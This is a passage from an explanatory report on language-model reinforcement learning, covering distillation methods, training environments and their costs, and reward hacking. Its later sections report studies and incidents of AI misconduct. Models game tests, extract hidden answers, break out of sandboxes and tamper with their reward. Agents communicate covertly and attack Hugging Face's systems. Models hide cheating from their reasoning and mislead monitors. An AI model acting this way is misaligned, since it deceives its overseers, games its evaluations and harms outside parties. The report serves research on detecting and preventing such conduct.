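On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine V4's specialists, gives feedback on every token. Kevin Lu explains the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) by comparing it to learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Imitating a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. It works as follows:

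1. The student model writes an attempt.
2. A stronger teacher model reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets a reward of log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. Training applies these rewards token by token, using the policy gradient.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.06. The reward is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the token becomes less likely. If the student gave 0.5 and the teacher 0.9, the reward is +0.59. In one of Lu's examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, when the right answer was that none would be left because they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final number, which followed from what came before. A pass-or-fail reward would have penalised every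 token in the answer equally.

The teacher only has to read the attempt, which is much faster than writing one, and it can grade an unfinished attempt. The savings can be large. The developers of Qwen3 compared two ways of continuing from the same model:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

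In another experiment, Lu trained a model with RL and then used it as the teacher for a copy of the original model. The copy matched the teacher's performance in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had taken 70, and Lu estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

But someone had to run RL first to produce that teacher. Qwen's 1,800 hours also exclude the teacher's training. According to Lu, most of RL's compute goes to searching for a good strategy, and teaching that strategy to another model is easy once RL has found it. Distillation therefore lets developers copy the results of RL with little compute, but a developer with the strongest model in the world still has to run the search.

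### When the teacher doesn't help

A model that scores higher than the student isn't always a useful teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and used its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what RL had added. It got worse by about the same amount with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers evidently favoured nearly the same tokens in the text the student wrote. Students learned much more from a teacher that had been through further RL. A teacher therefore needs capabilities the student lacks and a way of reasoning the student can follow.

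Li and colleagues also found that the grades become less reliable later in an attempt. This weakness matters most in long attempts, where a pass-or-fail reward provides the least information per token and denser feedback would be most valuable. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that got stuck repeating itself. The teacher also assigned a high probability to each repeated token, given the ones before, so the grades hardly discouraged the loop. Combining the teacher's grades with an ordinary reward may help. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites work in which reward-weighted versions of distillation allowed a student to surpass its teacher.

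### Learning from an error message

When a program fails, it often produces more information than a failing score. For example, the error message may show a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses such messages to make the model its own teacher. After the model writes an attempt, it recalculates the probability of each token with the error message in its prompt. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the tokens whose probability fell. The method doesn't need a stronger model, and recalculating the probabilities takes little compute.

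On 131 programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with self-distillation, compared with 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers seem to have trained and tested on the same problems, using extra hidden tests for the final score, so this result is weak evidence about performance on new problems. Their science and tool-use experiments used separate test questions. In these experiments, the feedback was one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question. After five hours of training, self-distillation was ahead of GRPO in seven of ten comparisons. In the best case, it took 50 minutes to reach the chemistry score that GRPO reached in five hours.

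Self-distillation also partly avoids the need for a teacher that can already do the task. In one of the programming runs, the model solved 42.5% of problems with feedback before training, and 48.3% without it afterward. The teacher had improved along with the student. Error messages can help before the first success, when every pass-or-fail reward is zero. On very hard problems, the method found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling from an unchanged model.

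The model has to understand the feedback. Self-distillation did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it gained an advantage that grew with model size. Hübotter and colleagues tested no models with more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the strongest models would gain.

### Does the waste matter?

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel describes RL as a way of manufacturing data. A developer uses compute to generate attempts, picks out the good ones with a checker, and trains the model to predict them. He argues that models have improved mainly because of more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example.

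People learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. Larger models learn more from each token, but by the Chinchilla scaling law, even an infinitely large one would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. A fourfold saving like Hübotter and colleagues' is useful, but it is tiny compared with this gap.

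Patel argues that data drives progress, citing Epoch AI's finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can use a model's public interface to copy its outputs but not its training tricks. This evidence is suggestive, but developers also publish many of their methods, which would help competitors catch up too.

The main reply to Patel's complaint, which he gives himself, is that a developer pays for training once and can then use the result in billions of sessions. The $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on RL for its larger model comes to about a quarter of a cent per session over a billion sessions. So a model can be worth training even if it needs more practice to learn a job than would ever be worth giving a person. The reply is strong for common work such as programming but much weaker for a task that only one company needs, because the same cost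 spread over 1,000 sessions would be $2,600 per session.

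## Where will the tasks and environments come from?

Teaching a model a job by RL takes both compute and tasks for the model to practise on. Developers could use the internet for pre-training, but Kourabi and Patel point out that nobody has fully assembled an equivalent for RL, so developers have to build most of their tasks from scratch.

### What an environment contains

An environment needs a starting state, tools, a task and a scorer. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, and they give several examples of environments.

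In a typical coding environment, the starting state is a copy of a software project with a bug and some tests that fail because of it. The agent's task is to fix the bug by editing files and running commands. The scorer then reruns the tests.

An office environment might contain a working imitation of Excel, with a table of raw sales data already open. The agent can click on menus and type in cells. Its task is to summarise revenue by region, and a program compares the result with a reference solution.

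Building an imitation of Excel takes a lot of engineering, but one imitation can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often supports only one task, because preparing another copy of a project takes little work.

### How quickly a model uses up its tasks

Because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a developer might replace the task with a harder one. Each task is therefore useful for only part of a training run, and the developer needs others that become solvable as the model improves.

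*DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents. Xiaomi's recent training used 1,568 tasks per update, and at that rate a developer would use all 85,000 in about 54 updates. After that, the developer would have to repeat tasks, and the model would improve less with each repeat.

Other published collections vary greatly in size. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the tasks behind a coding model from the Chinese developer Qwen. *Agent World Model* (2026) and *AgentMercury* (2026) both use language models to write environments, and those in *AgentMercury* imitate whole companies. Many of the coding tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

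| Published | Source | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 24,667 coding tasks | Bug fixes on GitHub |
| Dec 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 50,275 search tasks | Models, using web pages |
| Feb 2026 | *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 coding environments | Real bug reports and fixes |
| Feb 2026 | *Agent World Model* | 1,000 environments | Models |
| Mar 2026 | *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | About 800,000 coding tasks | Bugs planted in existing code |
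| Aug 2026 | *AgentMercury* | 43,300 tasks in 4,326 companies | Models |

The *AgentMercury* experiment used only 3,200 of its 43,300 tasks in 200 updates. At Xiaomi's rate, training would use the whole collection in 28 updates.

### What developers pay

Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that more than 35 companies had started selling environments. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a good copy of a complex product, such as the workplace messaging program Slack, at around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, but in rare cases they cost $20,000. A developer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment.

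DeepSeek extracted its 85,000 tasks from existing material or had models write them. At $1,000 each, the tasks would have cost $85 million, over 30 times what Xiaomi spent on the whole RL stage for its larger model.

Much of the price is for labor. Engineers build the software, while accountants, doctors or lawyers write the tasks, the expected solutions and the scoring rules. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 buys at most 2 to 20 hours of work. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, finding specialists is easier than managing them and checking their work. One interviewee worried about how to make sure contractors weren't just having language models do the job.

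In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should pay more per task. They predicted that each attempt at a task would soon average 500,000 tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, 64 attempts at one task would use $480 of compute in each training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving money on a task would make little sense if its poor quality wasted most of that compute.

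The principle is sound, but Erdil and his co-authors work for Mechanize, which sells elaborate tasks. Their figure also depends heavily on settings such as the number and length of attempts. A year later, Xiaomi was using 16 attempts per task, averaging at most 150,000 tokens each. At the same price per token, that comes to at most $36 a run, or $180 over five runs. A $2,000 task would cost far more than the compute used on it, although the leading American developers may well run longer attempts than Xiaomi does.

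Total spending on environments is large but much smaller than spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

Environments also lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, from autumn 2026, describes companies selling the same product to as many customers as possible before that happens. It estimates that American companies sell Chinese developers roughly $500 million worth of training data, including environments. A Chinese developer that buys what Anthropic or OpenAI has already bought can save compute, because it doesn't have to run experiments to learn which environments work.

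### The bet on thousands of environments

Nobody can build an environment for every job. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that developers are instead betting that a model that learns to do millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks on a vague problem despite mistakes. It could then learn an unfamiliar job from what it reads and does within a single session, without changing its weights. Patel notes that new employees often take six months to become useful, and that a long enough context window (the text a model can take into account at once) might hold six months of experience.

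The evidence so far supports a weaker version of the bet. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that RL on coding tasks also improved the model at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. But DeepSeek found that RL in coding and search environments alone did not improve its model's scores on three tests of using software tools. RL in 1,827 environments written by a model raised those scores substantially, even though the tests used tools and environments that DeepSeek's model hadn't seen in training. The two versions of DeepSeek's model may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that training carries over better when it resembles the new task.

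Variety also seems to help models work with unfamiliar software. When Qwen trained models to imitate successful coding attempts, they improved mostly when using the same program that had connected the agent to its tools in those attempts. Xiaomi's model practised with several such programs during RL and also improved with unfamiliar ones.

Scale AI's Chetan Rane, quoted by Kantrowitz, says there is proof of some generalisation "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane sells environments, and developers need more of them if skills don't carry over.

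None of these results comes close to testing whether practice at office work would teach a model to build a company. Patel sees a warning in a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models may get worse with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel admits that this may read too much into the remark, and it probably does. A model could have trouble with a long context because of how it stores text, even if its planning skills carried over.

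### Checkable but hard to repeat

Patel mainly objects that developers need more than an automatic check. They also need to repeat a task cheaply, many times in parallel and from the same starting point. He suggests this is an underrated reason for slow progress in computer use, where an agent operates ordinary software by clicking and typing. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, but models have improved at such tasks more slowly than at coding.

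For a coding task, a developer can give each of a thousand agents an identical copy of the project. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a cluster running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated workspaces for agents) at once. But a thousand agents can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) adds that websites show agents anti-bot checks only some of the time. An agent could therefore do the same thing twice and succeed only once, which makes it harder to tell which actions led to success.

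In the *CUA-Gym* experiment, training on more computer-use tasks raised the best performance a model could reach. This supports this explanation, since a shortage of practice evidently held back the runs with fewer tasks. But the shortage may not explain the whole gap between computer use and coding. Dwarkesh Patel gives other possible reasons, including a lack of good images and video in pre-training and the large amount of context that video takes up.

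Newer tests make the gap harder to measure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes the tasks in earlier tests as mostly short and narrow, and replaces them with complete professional workflows. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Agents could score poorly on this test while improving rapidly at short tasks. A high score might partly reflect coding ability, since the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can run commands as well as click. The test uses virtual computers and imitation websites, so even measuring computer use requires the kind of copying that Patel describes.

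Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write accurate copies of common software, and writing the copies would also give them useful coding practice. The copies need to be accurate, since a researcher told Barber and Denain that many existing environments are useless because they are buggy websites written by AI.

### Mining existing code

GitHub contains millions of problems that programmers have already solved. Kourabi and Patel describe how one public project, SWE-rebench, turns them into tasks. It began with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program then ran the project's tests before and after the change. The researchers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards, and every passing test still passed. These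 and other filters left 21,336 tasks, 4.7% of the original pull requests.

Planting bugs produces far more tasks. Qwen used models and simple rules to add bugs to working programs, and kept a bug only if it made an existing test fail and removing it made the test pass again. Qwen also generated a description of each problem for the agent to read. This produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages, over 30 times the number of DeepSeek's coding tasks.

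Planted bugs are probably less realistic than ones people made by accident, so it makes sense to use both. Private code is another source of accidental bugs. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups just for their code.

Researchers are applying similar methods to other material. The 2026 survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* describes projects that make environments from mathematics data, 30,000 software interfaces and Wikipedia text. But a page of text doesn't come with tests, so a person or a model has to supply the scorer.

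### Having a model write the tasks

DeepSeek's 1,827 general environments show how a model can create a problem that it can't easily solve. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. An agent picks a type of task, such as planning a trip, and fills a database with information from the web.
2. It writes tools for looking things up in the database.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task and another that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, it corrects the programs.
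4. It makes the task harder in stages, updating both programs each time.

One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Different rules apply to cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that satisfies every rule requires searching many combinations, but a program can check a finished plan almost instantly.

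DeepSeek tested the model on a sample of 50 tasks that the model itself had written. It solved only 12% on the first attempt and 26% within four attempts, while GPT-5 solved 62% on the first. So a model can write useful exercises for itself without a stronger model. The sample is small, but the result makes sense. When the model writes a task, it builds the problem and its solution together, but when it solves one, it has to start from the finished problem.

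For its search tasks, DeepSeek had agents choose obscure subjects, research them and write questions. Several versions of the model then tried to answer. DeepSeek kept a question only if it verified that the reference answer was correct and all the attempts were wrong. The final set of 50,275 tasks also includes some ordinary requests for help.

With a method like this, a model could in principle keep setting harder tasks as it improved, much as AlphaGo Zero always had an opponent of its own strength. DeepSeek used a fixed set of general tasks and discarded any that its model failed in all 100 attempts. Without that filter, it is hard to tell a difficult task from an impossible one. In *Agent World Model*, Qwen models of three sizes each left between 24% and 28% of the tasks unsolved throughout training. The paper treats this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some may be broken.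 One founder told Barber and Denain that a person should solve such a task without help before anyone trusts it.

### Learning from users

People who use AI products already give models millions of real tasks. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a developer's compute goes to running models for users, and considers it a waste that this work does so little to improve the models. Developers can also learn things from real use that a simulated office can't show them, such as what customers ask for and which mistakes a model tends to make in a particular company. According to Kourabi and Patel, carefully selected user data has helped Cursor and Windsurf, another coding tool, train competitive models without a large developer's resources.

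The difficulty is finding a good reward. According to Patel and Kourabi, OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to flatter users and agree with them partly because of RL on users' preferences. People often like agreement, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. Whether a programmer keeps the model's code is probably a better signal than whether they liked the answer, but people also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

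Customer requests are also hard to repeat. GRPO compares many attempts at the same task, whereas a customer usually wants one answer. The developer could reconstruct the customer's project and run the other attempts privately, but the reconstruction would be another environment that needs a scorer. The developer would also need permission to use the customer's data.

### Rewards that take weeks

In a laboratory, each attempt uses materials, equipment and somebody's time. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. Even at $100 each, that many experiments would cost $530 million, not including compute.

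Waiting would be an even bigger problem. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates had depended on a new experiment that took a week, the run would have lasted 200 years. Running more experiments at once would provide more results per week but wouldn't shorten the wait before the model could try something based on them. Training in medicine or materials science therefore has to get much more out of each result than R1-Zero did.

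Developers can run fewer laboratory experiments by testing most ideas on a computer first. Periodic Labs, a start-up that aims to train an AI scientist, plans to have models try ideas in increasingly accurate simulations and send only the promising ones to its laboratory. The measured results would determine the rewards. Developers can also score intermediate steps, using rubrics if necessary, although a well-planned experiment can still fail.

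Dwarkesh Patel's hardest examples are winning an election and building a rocket company. An election campaign takes months, and nobody can run the same one a thousand times to find out which decisions mattered. To become good at such work through RL, a model will have to learn most of the skills elsewhere, or learn far more from each attempt than current methods allow.

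## Does cheating on the reward limit how far this training can go?

RL rewards whatever passes the check, so a model can learn to exploit any fault in the check. Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the nth prime number, and three tests check that the program returns 2 for the first, 11 for the fifth and 29 for the tenth. A program that contains only those three answers gets the same reward as a real solution, even though it can't find any other prime. Getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

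Cheating on the reward is a problem older than language models. Anthropic gives the example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points at checkpoints. The AI circled the checkpoints endlessly and never finished the race, because circling earned more points.

### Why more training finds more faults

Suppose one attempt in 100,000 exploits a certain fault in the reward. A run of 1,000 attempts has only a 1% chance of including one. A run of 5.3 million, like R1-Zero's, would include about 53 even if the exploit stayed equally rare, and it would become more common because each success makes it more likely.

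Training reinforces cheating most strongly on hard tasks. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and a trick always passes. With a baseline of 0.2, the advantages of honest attempts average zero, while each use of the trick gets +0.8. The problem is worse when a task is impossible to pass honestly. If 15 honest attempts fail and one cheating attempt passes, GRPO gives the cheating attempt an advantage of +3.87 and each honest attempt −0.26. Such tasks can therefore do more damage than wasting compute, since cheating is the only behaviour they can reward.

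More capable models also have more ways to cheat. A model that only writes answers can guess what the tests contain, but an agent with a command line can look for the tests, edit them or interfere with the program that reports the result. A developer could catch the three-line prime program by testing it on a thousand random numbers, but an agent might then search for the file that contains those numbers.

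Cheating does harm partly by wasting training. If a model's pass rate rises from 40% to 70% and cheating accounts for 25 of those 30 points, only 5 points come from improved skill. If all 16 attempts in a group pass by the same trick, the task also stops pushing the model towards a real solution.

A model might also learn a more general lesson from cheating, for example that rules don't matter if breaking them raises the score. It could then misbehave on tasks unrelated to its training.

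### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

Anthropic tested this in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or by training it on invented articles about them. They then ran RL on coding tasks where those tricks worked and tested the model for unrelated misconduct. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom described this design and repeated it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

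Anthropic's models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in the unrelated tests. Training on the articles alone had not increased misbehavior, which suggests that the cheating during RL caused it.

Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), got less consistent results. They used four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters and three tricks, such as ending a program before its tests could run. With the tricks described in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat, even though the prompt told them not to. With the articles instead, only the two Olmo models did. These are the Olmo models' rates of misconduct in that version:

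| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

One test accounts for most of the effect, and its result varies greatly even between two runs of the same model. The articles made two of the four models behave worse before any RL, so cheating can't explain all of the misconduct. The results in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) were also mixed. A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat was more willing to sabotage oversight, but a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating scored 0% on the main measure of misconduct.

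Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three tricks, whereas a wide variety of them might teach it to seek reward in general. A later experiment fits that explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own RL environments that it knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated workspace, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved to the same degree.

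This is the best evidence that cheating can spread, because the environments were real and the comparison was with the same model. But the training mix was deliberately bad, so the evidence shows what a developer risks by doing nothing. It doesn't show how much harm a few overlooked faults cause.

One proposed remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to ask for the cheating during training. If the prompt requests a hack, the model can learn to hack when asked, rather than learning that it is the kind of model that breaks rules. Anthropic reports that a model trained on examples of cheating with such prompts did not learn to hack. In RL, Golechha and colleagues found the benefit less clear than MacDiarmid and colleagues had. The model Golechha's group trained learned to cheat under all six prompts they tried, and learned soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Inoculation may therefore stop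 cheating from spreading, but developers still have to repair the environments to avoid wasting training.

### How often do current models cheat?

In June 2026, cheating made it almost impossible for METR to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

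| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The same problem affects any attempt to measure what RL adds, because a before-and-after comparison overstates the gain if RL has also made the model better at cheating on the test.

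In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. These are minimum estimates, because another model searched the records for cheating and may have missed some.

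More capable models did not cheat more often overall, so AISI infers that the details of training matter more than raw ability. This is mildly encouraging for RL, since developers can change how they train a model without making it less capable. But the same rate of cheating becomes more dangerous as models get better at it. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's own systems from a service on the open internet.

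### The attack on Hugging Face

An impossible task also helped start the most serious known incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

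OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents who first looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key.

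This was an evaluation, so the agents received no reward and learned nothing from it. But the behaviour is what we would expect from a model that has learned to treat satisfying the scorer as its goal. That explains less well why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A model pursuing only its own score would have no reason to do that, except perhaps when it expected to fail anyway.

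Nobody has publicly traced the attack to particular training. After incidents like this, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether specific RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic looked for such a link in its own models and didn't find a clear one. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during tests that should have been cut off from the internet. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. This biased reasoning also appeared in RL transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had hypothesized that faulty environments were at least partly to blame for the models' recklessness. Both could be true, since recklessness and biased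 reasoning could have different causes, but the case against RL remains unproven.

### Why developers keep the chain of thought out of the reward

Models often write about their plans to cheat before they carry them out, but penalising those plans can train models to cheat without writing them down. Suppose a developer sets the reward to 0 whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. An attempt that cheats while writing only about the proper method still gets 1, and on an impossible task only such attempts do. The monitor is now part of the scorer, so RL reinforces attempts that exploit its faults, as it would with any other scorer.

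Developers therefore try to reward the model only for what it does, not for its reasoning. Training still changes the reasoning, because every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely, but it doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. OpenAI avoids rewarding the reasoning, which METR counts as one reason to think the company would notice worse misconduct. Anthropic tries to do the same, but found in spring 2026 that faulty settings had accidentally caused some runs to train on the chain of thought.

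The restraint has a price. Developers give up a detailed source of feedback about why an attempt went wrong, and have to judge the model by its actions and results, where cheating can be harder to recognise. They also accept reasoning that may be hard to read. (DeepSeek made a small exception when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in the right language.)

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward also doesn't guarantee that it is honest. AISI's models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a penalty for drifting from the starting model led the model to keep writing as if it were solving the problem even after it had learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that the penalty keeps the reasoning close to its original wording while the reward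 changes the final answer, though the researchers tested this in only a few runs.

A model's false statements can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran new monitors on its most serious incident, they missed it because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

### What the companies paused

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some RL because of these problems:

| Period in 2026 | Company | Interruption |
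|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its RL environments for about a month |
| Summer | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk environments for several weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused RL on its latest models meant for release for two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Held back its largest planned RL run |

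Anthropic interrupted training in February and April because of problems with the reward. In February, the model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to training only after repairing them.

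The summer pauses had more to do with containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company used its two-week pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pause similarly gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated workspaces.

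Both pauses were voluntary. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company withdrew the promise in February.

Before restarting its largest run, OpenAI also ran training and evaluations on a smaller scale to assess how its models behaved and test its safeguards. The run now depends on stronger evidence of good conduct throughout training. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI also requires an evaluation of Astra's conduct before wider use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. By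 then, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

Conditions like these affect RL more than pre-training. A model in pre-training only predicts existing text, whereas a model in RL runs code and uses tools, so it can do damage before release. A developer could in principle continue pre-training during such a pause, which would reduce RL's share of compute. In practice, security work can slow both. Anthropic moved researchers from both to this work, along with about 150 product engineers.

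### A limit or a cost?

The known expenses and delays from dealing with cheating would not stop a company that spends billions on compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference adds about 20% to the compute it uses. In Xiaomi's recipe, generating the model's attempts at tasks accounted for 43.8% of the cost of RL, so adding 20% to that step would make RL about 9% more expensive. If a tenth of DeepSeek's 85,000 agent tasks each needed an hour of a specialist's time at $100, the work would cost $850,000. A two-week pause is 4% of a year, although the delays would add up if every stronger model needed a new pause.

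These calculations assume that somebody notices the fault, and the strongest argument for a real limit is that faults may go unnoticed. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and other flawed environments passed every check. Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to cheat and give reviewers more to read. If RL keeps growing faster than developers can check environments, more of it will reward the wrong thing, and extra compute will make the problem worse.

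But RL is also one of the main ways to train better conduct. Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through RLHF on ordinary chats, and now thinks this is largely why their good behaviour didn't carry over to tool use. When it later added more RL environments meant to teach good conduct, biased reasoning became less common. In a simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI also credits Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in how it graded attempts during RL. This kind of safety work makes RL a larger part of developers' effort, even when it slows the rest of their training.

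The results for Astra show how hard it is to judge whether such training has worked. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Yet on 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had built its test around the Hugging Face attack while it was training Astra to respect restrictions, so Astra may have improved mainly in situations like that attack.

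METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could make it more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It also said that ordinary tests before release can't determine whether this has happened, because investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.
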